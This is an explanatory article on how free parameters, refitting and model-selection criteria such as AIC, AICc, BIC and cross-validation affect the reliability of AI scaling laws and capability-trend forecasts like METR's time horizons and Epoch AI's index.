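# Free parameters and refitting in scaling-law and capability-trend models

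## Scaling laws, capability trends and the parameters fitted to them

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI system's performance to the resources used to train it, such as the size of its neural network, the amount of training text or the amount of computing power. A capability trend describes how the performance of the best AI systems has risen with their release dates. To produce either one, researchers choose a type of curve, adjust the numbers in it until it closely matches the results already measured, and use it to predict the performance of systems that haven't been built yet.

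Large decisions depend on these readings. Scaling laws shape how new systems are designed and how computing budgets are divided, as Mlodozeniec and Frei point out in *Ambiguous Fits* (2026). Capability trends have a wider audience. The best-known, a chart from the research non-profit METR, helped to set off the campaign for a slowdown in AI development, as Nguyen and Fithian recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026).

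The field uses both "parameter" and "model" in two senses. Machine-learning engineers use "parameters" for the weights of a neural network, often billions of numbers set by training, while statisticians use it for the few numbers in a formula that are set by fitting. Both senses appear in Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, where the scaling law has five parameters in the statistical sense and takes the number of parameters in the network as one of its inputs. The term *free parameter* avoids this confusion by meaning only a number in the curve that someone chose to fit the data, while *network size* means the number of weights. "Model" can likewise mean either the formula or the trained network. Nguyen and Fithian keep the word for statistical models and call the trained networks "AIs". Using *curve* for the formula and *AI system* for the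 network also keeps the two distinct.

### A power law with a floor

A simple scaling law in common use is

L = E + A/N^a

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the system predicts text that it did not see in training. N is network size. The other three symbols are free parameters. E is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the network became. A sets how far the loss of small networks lies above the floor, and the exponent a sets how fast that gap closes as networks grow. With an exponent of 0.3, every tenfold increase in size halves the gap, so if the floor is 2 and a network with 100 million weights has a loss of 3, the curve gives 2.5 at a billion weights and 2.25 at ten billion.

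Some researchers leave the floor out, which removes a free parameter and makes the curve a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. But real losses flatten as they near the floor, and a straight line can fit that flattening only with a shallower slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that the fitted exponent can then easily be less than half its correct value. A fit that includes a floor can still get the exponent wrong, because an error in one parameter affects the others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a wrongly estimated floor also distorts the exponent.

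Most current work adds a term for the amount of training data, D, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words):

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Choshen and colleagues use this five-parameter law, which Hoffmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. Mlodozeniec and Frei call it arguably the most popular form for fitting scaling laws.

### Trends over time

An exponential capability trend is a straight line through the logarithm of some measure of ability:

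log h = b0 + b1 × date

The line has two free parameters, its level on day zero (b0) and its slope (b1). Because the line is straight in log h, h grows exponentially, with a doubling time of log 2 divided by b1. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured 12 frontier systems released between 2019 and 2025 and estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At 207 days per doubling, h grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

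The h in their equation is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR estimates it by running each system on a suite of tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve of success against task length. The horizon measures difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions against reading it as how long a system can work alone. The same page describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

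The other recurring series in this field is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores on 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, on which a system ranks higher for doing well on harder benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the units arbitrarily by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between systems are meaningful.

Epoch AI fits its trend to the index itself, without taking a logarithm. Using data from September 2026, it estimates a rise of 14 points a year for "reasoning" systems since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for systems of the older type. The two rates come from separate straight lines, each with two free parameters, fitted to 13 reasoning systems and 10 of the older type.

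### Residuals, overfitting and extrapolation

A residual is the difference between a measured result and the curve's value at the same point. Fitting means choosing the free parameters that make the residuals small overall, most often by minimising the sum of their squares. For scaling laws, many researchers use residuals of the logarithm of the loss and give large ones less weight than squaring would. The pattern of the residuals can also be informative. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found that their curves overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on a coding benchmark and underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's. They took this as weak evidence that the two developers had optimised for different skills, a difference that a single capability number cannot express.

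Some of every residual is noise. Choshen and colleagues collected reports that training the same network again from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. A curve with enough free parameters can overfit, which means it fits this noise and its residuals on the observed points shrink while its predictions of new points get worse. Small samples can also make a fit look better than it is. When Ho and colleagues tried to predict time horizons from other measures, their capability scale reached an R² (the share of variation that a line accounts for) of 0.85. A single mathematics benchmark reached 0.97, but only about ten systems had both a benchmark score and a time horizon. They put little trust in the higher figure because high correlations are much easier to get with few points.

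How far a fitted curve can be trusted also depends on whether it is used to interpolate, within the range of the fitted data, or to extrapolate beyond it, to larger systems or later dates. Nearly every use of a scaling law or capability trend is extrapolation, and how well a curve interpolates is a poor guide to how well it extrapolates. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) showed this in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They trained an image-recognition network, recorded its error as the number of training examples grew to 500 million, and fitted power laws with a floor to those points. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 were nearly identical over this range. An exponent of 0.24 fitted best, but 0.40 best predicted the results between one and two billion examples.

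The spread can be far wider. Mlodozeniec and Frei give two power laws that both fit synthetic data with a misfit within 1% of the lowest attainable. Extrapolated to 300 times the range of the data, the two laws differ 74.6-fold in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. On four sets of real training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei searched for curves that fitted at least as well as the one a standard procedure returns, and found differences of 14-fold to 146-fold. Unlike the synthetic result, these differences partly reflect poor fitting rather than true ambiguity, because the standard procedure stops short of the best fit.

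Real forecasts have also been inaccurate. In *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024), two training recipes departed from their fitted power laws at around 10 and 30 times the computing power of the runs used for fitting. The curves were right about the general direction but too imprecise for their purpose, which was choosing between the recipes.

Epoch AI's published table marks every date after 9 June 2026 as "beyond fitted range". In August 2025, well inside the range, its 90% prediction interval for the next frontier system is about 6 points wide. By 1 January 2027 it is about 10 points wide, from 166 to 176. The widening reflects uncertainty about the slope and the scatter of systems around the line. The interval does not account for the possibility that the trend bends, because all 500 refits used to compute it are straight lines.

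### How many numbers, and how often chosen again

For any fitted curve, a reader can ask how many parameters were fitted and how often they were refitted. Refitting means estimating a parameter separately for each dataset, benchmark, model family or AI system, or again when new results arrive.

A hypothetical example shows why counting a law's parameters is not enough. Suppose a laboratory has trained 40 networks, five in each of eight families. Networks in a family share an architecture and a source of training data, and differ only in size and amount of data. The laboratory fits the five-parameter law once to all 40 results. Five parameters are too few to fit 40 points exactly, so the curve will miss many of them, and the size of those errors shows how good the law is.

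Now the laboratory refits the same law to each family separately, so each fit has five parameters and five points. Unless noise has moved the points into a pattern the formula cannot match, the curve can pass through all five and leave no residuals. It could have done the same if the five losses had been somewhat different, so the fit does not test the law. Yet the formula is the same in both cases, so "a five-parameter law" accurately describes either.

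| Way of fitting the 40 results | Free parameters in all | Points minus parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One law for all eight families | 5 | 35 |
| A separate floor for each family, four shared parameters | 12 | 28 |
| The whole law refitted for each family | 40 | 0 |

The middle row is a compromise in which some parameters take one value for all families and others vary between families. Another option is partial pooling, which lets a parameter vary but pulls each family's value towards the average. Scores such as AIC add a penalty for every free parameter, so they can be used to compare these options.

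Refitting can be legitimate. Choshen and colleagues found that all five parameters often differ dramatically between model families. Using a single value for families that differ also causes errors. The dispute in each case is over whether the groups differ enough to justify the extra parameters.

The practice is widespread. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits a three-parameter power law with a floor to seven points for each combination of replicator (one repetition of the experiment), dataset and learning method. That makes 1,648 fits and 4,944 fitted parameters for 11,536 training runs. Each fit has only four more points than parameters. The study also pools the repetitions and fits one law to each of the 80 pairs of dataset and method, which takes 240 parameters.

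Refitting over time is harder to notice because the new curve replaces the old one. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The estimated doubling time for systems released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 because of changes in the tasks and in the selection of systems in the fit, not in the systems themselves. METR judged the new suite an improvement and the change in the trend a natural consequence of having no rigid rule for selecting tasks.

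The points that a trend line is fitted to can themselves be fitted estimates. For their version of the capability scale, Ho and colleagues estimated one capability for each of 179 AI systems, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. They fixed two of these values to set the scale, which left 253 free parameters to estimate from 1,324 scores. Fitting a trend through the frontier systems adds two more parameters. Epoch AI fits its index jointly in the same way, so a system's value may shift slightly when results for other systems are added.

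### Few points, and no second run

More data would make the fitted curves less uncertain, but little is available. Mlodozeniec and Frei observe that scaling-law datasets often hold only a few dozen points. Frontier series are even shorter. Kwa and colleagues use 12 systems, and METR's revision uses 11 state-of-the-art systems, down from 17 before it. Nguyen and Fithian use 26 AI systems, not only state-of-the-art ones. Fitting a straight line to Epoch AI's 13 reasoning systems leaves 11 degrees of freedom. Allowing one bend, with a fitted date and a new slope afterwards, leaves nine.

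The horizons in METR's trend are not fully independent. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are hard for their length, every system's measured horizon will be too short. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of their trend than in any one horizon. But the shared error also means that twelve horizons give less information about the level of the curve than twelve independent measurements would.

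Researchers also cannot easily repeat the measurements that matter most, because large training runs cost too much to repeat just to measure how much the loss varies by chance. Choshen and colleagues found that a single anomalous network can distort a whole fit, and that without further information it is difficult to tell whether a given run came out unusually well or badly. They recommend training more networks of different sizes, which can be small, with five as a safe minimum. A laboratory fitting a scaling law can do this, but a forecaster fitting a capability trend has to wait for the next model release.

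Readers cannot always tell from a published scaling law how many choices went into fitting it. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that they often omit details needed to reproduce the work. Its checklist of what to report includes the form of the power law, the number of networks trained, and the starting values for the fitting procedure.

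## How AIC, BIC, cross-validation and Bayesian methods penalise extra parameters

Adding a free parameter to a formula never worsens its best fit to the observed points, because the new parameter can take the value that leaves the old curve unchanged. A fair comparison between formulas with different numbers of parameters therefore has to allow for the improvement that extra parameters bring simply by fitting noise. Several methods estimate that improvement, and most start from the likelihood.

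The likelihood, L, is the probability (for continuous measurements, the probability density) that a fitted curve gives to the observed results. A curve predicts only one value at each point, so calculating L also requires a noise model. Researchers usually assume Gaussian (bell-shaped) scatter around the curve and estimate its variance from the same data. Results closer to the curve are then more probable, and the curve with the highest likelihood is the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Statisticians work with the logarithm, ln L, because the contributions of independent points then add up.

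### Why the observed points overstate the fit

Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, derives the size of the effect from coin tosses. Suppose a fair coin lands heads 55 times in 100. A hypothesis with no free parameters fixes the chance of heads at 0.5. With one free parameter, the best fit is 0.55, which raises the log-likelihood (ln L) by 0.50. But because the coin is fair, ln L over another 100 tosses will be 0.50 lower on average for 0.55 than for 0.5. The fitted value's ln L is therefore about one unit higher on the original tosses than it will be, on average, on new ones.

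Fifty-five heads is a typical result, one standard deviation from 50. Norton finds the same amounts when averaging over all possible results: a fitted value fits its own data half a unit better than the true value does, and fits new data half a unit worse. Each amount is half the squared error of the estimate, measured in units of its standard error, and that squared error averages 1 whatever the coin's true bias. With d separate parameters, the two amounts add up to an excess of d units. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) derives the same split for statistical models in general, provided the sample is large.

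### AIC, AICc and BIC

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), which Hirotugu Akaike proposed in 1973, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each of the k free parameters and multiplies the result by −2:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

The curve with the lowest AIC should best predict a new dataset of the same kind. The best prediction here is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the predicted distribution of results and the true one. AIC omits a constant that is unknown but the same for every curve, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In Norton's example of 100 coin tosses, fixing the probability of heads at 0.5 gives a better score than fitting it to the data whenever there are 43 to 57 heads. A fair coin falls outside that range about 13% of the time, and AIC then selects the model with an unnecessary parameter.

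One unit per parameter is a large-sample result, and with few points the excess is bigger. AICc adds a correction that depends on n, the number of points:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k+1)/(n−k−1)

Nariaki Sugiura derived the corrected AIC (AICc) in 1978 for linear regression with Gaussian noise, as *Difference image analysis* (2015) recounts. Hurvich and Tsai extended its use to small samples in regression and time series in 1989. Most scaling laws are not linear in their parameters, so the correction is approximate for them.

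The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, has a penalty that grows with the data:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

*Log-symmetric quantile regression models* (2020) describes BIC as maximising the probability of choosing the true model from the candidates, whereas AIC is meant to select the model that predicts best. BIC's penalty per parameter is ln n, compared with 2 for AIC, so BIC penalises parameters more heavily once there are at least eight data points. As data accumulate, the chance of keeping a superfluous parameter falls towards zero under BIC but settles near 16% under AIC. The 16% chance is tolerable if the goal is prediction, because with plentiful data a superfluous parameter has an estimate close to zero and does little harm within the range of the data.

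With Gaussian noise of constant variance, −2 ln L equals n ln(RSS/n) plus a constant, where RSS is the residual sum of squares. All three scores then take the form

n ln(RSS/n) + penalty

RSS/n is the residual variance. The noise variance is itself an estimate from the data, so it belongs in k.

### How much better a quadratic has to fit

A straight line has two coefficients and a noise variance, so k = 3, and a quadratic has k = 4. Under the Gaussian form of each criterion, the quadratic gets the lower score if the line's residual variance is more than exp(d/n) times the quadratic's, where d is the quadratic's penalty minus the line's.

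| Number of points | AIC | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.40 | 1.35 | 148 |
| 15 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| 50 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

With 50 data points, the criteria set nearly the same threshold for adding a parameter. With 15, about the length of a frontier capability trend, the improvement in fit required under AICc is roughly twice that under AIC. With 12, the number of systems in the original METR trend, an extra parameter must reduce the residual sum of squares by a factor of 1.18 under AIC, 1.23 under BIC and 1.48 under AICc.

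The surprising figure of 148 for six points results from how poorly six points determine the noise. A quadratic with three coefficients leaves three degrees of freedom for estimating the variance, and the estimate is often far too small. The likelihood divides each squared error by this estimate, so the result depends on the average of the estimate's reciprocal. A formula in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models* (2025) gives an average of six times the true value for the quadratic and three times for the straight line.

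Six new points differ from the fitted quadratic by a total squared error that averages nine noise variances, six from their own noise and three from errors in the coefficients. The noise variance is on average 6 times the fitted variance, so dividing by the fitted variance gives 9 × 6 = 54, against 6 for the observed points. The difference, 48, is the AICc penalty for the quadratic. The same calculation for the straight line gives 8 × 3 − 6 = 18. The penalties differ by 30, or 5 per point, so AICc prefers the quadratic only if it reduces the squared error on the observed points by a factor of more than exp(5), about 148. AICc is undefined for a cubic at n = 6, because n−k−1 is zero.

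AICc's small-sample correction makes it much less likely to favour a quadratic when the true relation is a straight line. With six data points and Gaussian noise around a true line, the quadratic has the lower AIC in about 36% of samples and the lower BIC in about 38%, but the lower AICc in only about one in 4,000. However, AICc also misses a genuine bend at six points unless the noise is tiny.

### Description length and marginal likelihood

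Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats a curve as a way of compressing data. The compressed message contains the curve's parameter values followed by the residuals, and the best curve is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Extra parameters shorten the encoding of the residuals but take up space themselves. Each parameter needs only as many digits as the data can justify, and because standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√n, it adds about ½ ln n to the message length. The total, ½k ln n − ln L, is half of BIC, so this simple version ranks curves as BIC does. More refined versions measure how many different datasets a formula could fit, instead of counting its parameters.

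Bayesian statisticians begin with a prior, a probability distribution over a parameter's possible values, chosen before seeing the data. The marginal likelihood is the average of L over the prior, whereas AIC and BIC use its maximum. A wide prior puts most of its probability on values that fit badly, which lowers the average. If the prior for one parameter is flat over a width W and the data determine that parameter with a standard error s, the log of the marginal likelihood falls below the maximum of ln L by about ln(W/(2.5s)).

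Suppose the data determine a scaling exponent with a standard error of 0.01. The marginal likelihood penalises this parameter by 3.7 units of log-likelihood if the researcher's prior was uniform from 0 to 1, and by 2.5 if it was uniform from 0.2 to 0.5. AIC subtracts one unit in both cases. BIC is a large-sample approximation to −2 times the log of the marginal likelihood, and it leaves out the prior's width. This makes BIC easier to compute, but it also means researchers can use it without stating how wide their prior is, which they must do to compute the marginal likelihood.

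*The Nanohertz Gravitational Wave Astronomer* (2021) points out that AIC and BIC penalise every parameter, whereas the marginal likelihood penalises only those that the data constrain. If a capability-trend model includes a break at an unknown date after the last observation, AIC adds 4 for the two extra parameters, the date of the break and the slope after it. The marginal likelihood does not change, because every value of those parameters fits the existing results equally well. Neither the higher AIC nor the unchanged marginal likelihood is evidence about whether the trend will bend.

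### Cross-validation and ELPD-LOO

Cross-validation measures prediction error directly and needs no count of parameters. In K-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the points into K groups (typically ten), fits the curve K times with a different group left out each time, and scores the predictions for the points left out. Leave-one-out cross-validation uses as many groups as points. Each fit uses slightly less data than the final curve will, so the estimated error is a little too high.

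Leave-one-out cross-validation penalises extra parameters because they let each point pull the fitted curve more strongly towards itself. For a least-squares fit with linear coefficients, the error at a left-out point is its ordinary residual divided by 1 − h, where the leverage h measures how strongly the point pulls the curve. The leverages add up to the number of coefficients. With six evenly spaced points, leaving out an end point multiplies its residual by 2.1 for a straight line and by 5.6 for a quadratic. For the two middle points, the factors are 1.2 and 1.6.

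The Bayesian counterpart scores whole predictive distributions. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define the expected log pointwise predictive density (ELPD) as the log probability density that a fitted model is expected to give to each point of a new dataset, summed over the points. Since the new dataset does not exist, ELPD-LOO uses the observed points in its place. For each one it takes the log density that the model gives to that point after fitting to all the others, and it adds up the results:

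ELPD-LOO = Σ ln p(yᵢ | all points except yᵢ)

A higher ELPD-LOO is better, and multiplying it by −2 puts it on the same scale as AIC. The model's score on the data used to fit it, minus ELPD-LOO, serves as an effective number of parameters. Under partial pooling this can be well below the nominal count, because pooling pulls parameters towards their average and leaves them only partly free. Vehtari and colleagues also give a shortcut that estimates ELPD-LOO from a single fit, and a diagnostic that identifies points influential enough to make the shortcut unreliable. In a short trend, these are most likely to be the points at either end.

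Users commonly report a standard error with a difference in ELPD-LOO, but it can understate the uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) compared a linear regression with a version that had one more coefficient, using 2,000 simulated datasets for each setting, with between 16 and 1,024 points. The standard error tended to be too small when there were few points and when the two models made similar predictions. More data did not fully solve the problem for similar models. If the extra coefficient is truly zero, the distribution of errors stays skewed at any sample size, and leave-one-out still chooses the larger model in some datasets. Jun Shao proved in 1993 that leave-one-out with squared errors need not converge on the true model.

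### Seven points and four formulas

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, used AICc to choose scaling laws from very short series. They trained neural networks to predict how metals respond to light, using a dataset of about 201,000 computed materials. One series varied the training data in seven steps from 2,500 to 160,000 materials, and the other varied network size in seven steps from about 100,000 to 100 million weights. Each point was the average loss of three training runs. They ran both series for each of three network designs: the CGC and TC variants of OptiMetal2B, and the more elaborate OptiMetal3B.

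Four formulas were fitted to each series, and AICc was calculated for each fit. A plain power law has two parameters, and a power law with a floor has three. A smoothly broken power law, whose slope changes gradually around a break, also has three, or four if its amplitude is free.

| Series | Plain | Floor | Broken | Broken, free amplitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data, 2B (CGC) | −36.20 | −29.20 | −57.74 | −49.89 |
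| Data, 2B (TC) | −34.87 | −27.87 | −44.88 | −38.72 |
| Data, 3B | −39.91 | −32.91 | −57.70 | −48.48 |
| Network size, 2B (CGC) | −41.67 | −60.97 | −48.73 | −50.34 |
| Network size, 2B (TC) | −27.99 | −54.73 | −56.10 | −44.71 |
| Network size, 3B | −44.40 | −51.17 | −47.24 | −47.04 |

The three-parameter broken law has the lowest score for data in all three designs. For network size, the floored law has the lowest score in two designs, but in OptiMetal2B (TC) a broken law scores 1.37 points lower. That broken law has three parameters in the table but four in the accompanying text. Großmann and colleagues still adopted the floored law for OptiMetal2B (TC) to compare the designs consistently.

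In these scores, k does not count the noise variance. In the data series, adding a floor raises the AICc by 7.00 each time. With seven points, this equals the increase in the penalty from k = 2 to k = 3, so the floor does not improve the fit. If k included the variance, it would go from 3 to 4 and the penalty would rise by 14.

Including it makes the test stricter, because a third curve parameter must now reduce the residual variance of the plain power law by a factor of at least 7.4. In the data series, the tabulated scores imply that the break reduces it by factors of 59, 11 and 35, so the broken law is still selected in all three designs. In the network-size series, the floor reduces it by factors of 43 and 124 for the OptiMetal2B variants but only 7.15 for OptiMetal3B, where the plain power law scores 0.23 points lower. The floored law has the lowest score in only one of the three designs.

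The small-sample correction also strongly affects which formula is selected. Plain AIC or BIC would select the four-parameter formula in all six comparisons. This would change little for data, since that formula also has a break. For network size, it would replace a law that levels off at a floor with one that keeps falling, and the two lead to opposite recommendations about training much larger networks.

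Seven points can therefore support the claim that the slope changes as data increase, but they are much weaker evidence of how it changes. The fitted breaks lie between about 27,000 and 52,000 materials, which leaves only two or three points on the steeper side. The three-parameter formula also links the position of the break to the level of the loss. Given the fitted exponents, the loss at the break must be between 0.83 and 0.86, so measuring it in different units could move the break. Making the amplitude a free parameter removes this link and cuts the residual variance by a further factor of two to three. With seven points, however, AICc requires a factor of at least 7.4 to justify the additional parameter, or 403 if the parameter count k includes the noise variance.

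Großmann and colleagues also trained networks across combinations of data and network size. The steepening reappeared in large networks, while networks of about a million weights followed a plain power law. They compared two formulas for the whole grid, and the better one had a lower AICc by 91 points for OptiMetal2B and 74 for OptiMetal3B. Both formulas have five parameters, so the penalty cancels out. Both also include a break, so the comparison cannot show whether the break is necessary.

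The AICc correction depends on the number of points per parameter, so it can still matter for a longer series. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) fits formulas with 17 or more parameters to 76 losses. For 18 parameters, the AIC penalty is 36 and the correction adds another 12. The formula that the study adopts has the lowest AICc and BIC among those with 18 parameters. These formulas all receive the same penalty, so their ranking depends only on fit. On longer training runs left out of the fit, the adopted formula predicts about as well as the best alternative.

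### Where the penalties stop applying

AIC's penalty of 2k for k parameters assumes that some setting of the parameters describes the truth. Norton calls this the key assumption, and *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* (2026) makes it explicitly in its review of AIC. *Difference image analysis* describes AIC as designed for a truth too complex for any candidate to match. The two accounts are compatible because AIC can usefully rank approximations, but 2k is the right penalty only if the approximation is close. Otherwise, the exact correction has further terms.

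The standard formulas also treat errors as independent, although those in METR's horizons, for example, are partly correlated. A run of neighbouring points that are all slightly too high then looks like curvature. If a researcher enters each of 15 results twice, the factor by which a quadratic must reduce the residual sum of squares to be preferred under AIC falls from 1.14 to 1.07, although the data contain no new information. A likelihood that includes the correlations avoids this double counting, but a dozen points are too few to estimate the correlations well. The noise model also has to be right, since every value of L depends on it.

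For forecasting, the most troublesome assumption is that new points will come from the same range as the old ones. AIC estimates performance over repetitions of the same experiment. Sivula and colleagues define ELPD for new data from the same source and do not address shifts in the data. Random cross-validation folds have the same limitation, because most left-out points have neighbours on both sides. Forecasters need to predict values beyond the last point, so some tests hold out the latest dates instead.

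Estimating an extra parameter can add far more error to a forecast than to predictions within the series. Suppose a series has 15 results at equal intervals, and the forecast date is as far beyond the last result as the whole series is long. Within the series, estimating a quadratic's extra coefficient adds an average of one-fifteenth of the noise variance to the expected squared error. At the forecast date it adds 43 times the noise variance, or about 650 times as much. Sivula and colleagues conclude that when two models make similar predictions, a researcher risks little predictive performance by picking either one. That conclusion holds for new data that resemble the old but not for extrapolation, as Mlodozeniec and Frei's diverging power laws showed.

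If the truth is a quadratic, evidence from within the range is still relevant outside it. Curvature large enough to be worth estimating in one place is worth estimating everywhere, even though errors matter more further out. But if the trend will flatten or accelerate in a way that none of the candidates can express, a low AIC does not protect against a bad extrapolation. Wayne Myrvold and William Harper described cases in 2002 in which AIC chose hypotheses that extrapolated badly. Norton replies that we should expect good extrapolation only when the true hypothesis is among the candidates, so such failures do not count against AIC when people use it for what it can do. This defends AIC, but it does not help a forecaster who cannot check whether the true hypothesis is among the candidates.

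The model with the lowest AIC does not always extrapolate best. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) fitted growth curves from toy programs that discover equations. A stretched exponential had the lowest AIC in 49% of 213 short curves and a power law in only 16%, yet the power law gave the best extrapolations. In five runs that continued for at least 200 rounds, a saturating power law, which levels off, fitted best in all five.

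## What a parameter count leaves out

In 2018 Steven Piantadosi published an equation with one free parameter that can fit any set of points as closely as desired. Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) describes his example, a scatter of points in the shape of an elephant. AIC's penalty for this equation is 2, the same as for any other curve with one free parameter. A curve can therefore be more or less flexible than its parameter count k suggests.

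### Data stored in digits

A single parameter can fit many results by storing them in its digits. Suppose three results are 0.52, 0.31 and 0.87. Writing their digits one after another gives 0.523187, which begins with the first result. Multiplying by 100 and dropping the whole part leaves 0.3187, which begins with the second. Repeating the step leaves 0.87, the third. The one number reproduces all three results to within 0.01, and a longer number could reproduce three thousand.

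Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, does this in binary, where doubling a number and dropping the whole part moves every digit one place to the left. A change of variable then turns the procedure into a smooth formula:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is a point's position in the series (0, 1, 2 and so on), τ is a fixed number of binary digits per point, and α is the only free parameter. To store 1,000 points at eight binary digits each, α needs about 2,400 decimal digits. Boué also stored 95 daily values of the S&P 500 share index in about 230 digits. The curve matched the 95 values and then jumped randomly within their range, because α held no more data.

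Boué therefore distrusts parameter counts, including those in AIC and BIC, and prefers measures such as minimum description length. The approximation of ½ ln n per parameter would fail here too, but the full message length would not, because writing out α takes as much space as writing out the data.

Nobody forecasts AI progress with this function, but milder versions of the problem affect any formula that is not linear in its parameters. For such formulas, *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* (2010) states that the residuals of N points can have anywhere from zero to N−1 degrees of freedom, and it calls the usual figure, N minus the number of parameters, an unjustified guess. The guess is reasonable for a scaling law when the data determine every parameter well, because the curve then responds almost linearly to small changes in the parameters. Five or seven points often do not determine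 them that well.

### Parameters that move together

A parameter count can also overstate flexibility. Choshen and colleagues fitted five parameters for each model family, then calculated the principal components of the fitted values, which are the independent directions in which they vary most. Three components explained 99.49% of the variance. Two of them linked the parameters for the same input. Across families, log A rose almost linearly with a, the exponent for network size, and log B did the same with b, the exponent for data.

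The encoder-decoder family T5-Pile was an exception, and four families trained with repeated passes over the same data showed a different relation between B and b. Choshen and colleagues conclude that scaling laws might have fewer degrees of freedom than the literature assumes.

Some of this coupling comes from how the formula is written. In the term A/N^a, A is the value for a network with a single weight, far outside the data. If a rises by 0.01, ln A must rise by 0.21 to keep the term unchanged at a billion weights. The term then changes by only 2.3% at 100 million or ten billion weights, so noise can easily shift both estimates together. Measuring N in billions of weights would remove much of the correlation without changing any curve. The 99.49% also depends on units, because parameters with a wide numerical range dominate the variance unless the analyst rescales them. Choshen and colleagues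 give the figure without mentioning any rescaling.

Correlation alone does not reduce overfitting either. Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013) point out in *Effective Degrees of Freedom* that in linear regression, the total variance of the fitted values depends on how many linearly independent predictors there are, not on how correlated they are. To benefit from the correlation, a researcher has to build it into the law, for example by making ln A a linear function of a, and ln B a linear function of b, with the same two lines for every family. For a laboratory with eight families, this would reduce the free parameters from 40 to 28, with three for each family and four for the shared lines. Choshen and colleagues leave such formulas to future work.

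### Effective degrees of freedom

Statisticians have a measure that depends on how a fit behaves instead of how many parameters it has. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, gives the standard definition, which dates from the 1980s:

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is a measured result, ŷᵢ is the fitted value at the same point, and σ² is the noise variance. The covariance measures how much the fitted value tends to rise when the measured result happens to come out higher. A curve fixed before anyone saw the data has zero effective degrees of freedom, a least-squares straight line has two, and Boué's one-parameter curve through 95 share prices has about 95. The total squared error on new results at the same inputs exceeds the total on the observed results by 2σ² × df on average, so df replaces k in the penalty.

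A prior lowers a parameter's effective number of degrees of freedom (df). Suppose the data alone would determine a scaling exponent with a standard error s of 0.05, and a researcher adds a Gaussian prior centred on 0.3 with standard deviation w. The estimate then moves a fraction w²/(w² + s²) of the way from 0.3 to the value that best fits the data, and this fraction is the exponent's df. The calculation is exact for linear formulas and approximate for scaling laws.

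| Standard deviation of the prior | Effective degrees of freedom of the exponent | Total for a five-parameter law |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 1 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 4.04 |

A regularisation term has the same effect. It is added to the sum of squared residuals and grows as a parameter moves away from a preferred value. Adding σ²(a − 0.3)²/w² gives the same estimate as the prior. Strongly correlated parameters have large individual standard errors, so a prior of moderate width can remove much of their freedom while hardly affecting the combinations that the data determine well.

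A narrow prior can bias the estimate. If the true exponent is 0.4, the narrowest prior in the table keeps the estimate near 0.304 on average. A low df doesn't reflect this bias, because df measures only how much worse the curve will do on new results than on old ones.

Searching among formulas raises a fit's degrees of freedom. *Degrees of Freedom* (2023) explains that a fit uses exactly k degrees of freedom if the researcher chooses k predictors before seeing the data, but more if the researcher uses the data to choose the best k. Tibshirani simulated regressions with 20 points and ten candidate predictors. When the search kept slightly fewer than three predictors on average, the fit used about nine degrees of freedom. The lasso, a method that selects predictors and also shrinks their coefficients, used only as many degrees of freedom as the number of predictors it selected, because the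 shrinkage offset those added by the search.

If an analyst tries ten independent correction terms, none of them real, and keeps the one that fits best, that term uses about 3.8 degrees of freedom, according to a formula that Ye derived in 1998 and Tibshirani quotes. Its AIC penalty should therefore be 7.6 rather than 2.

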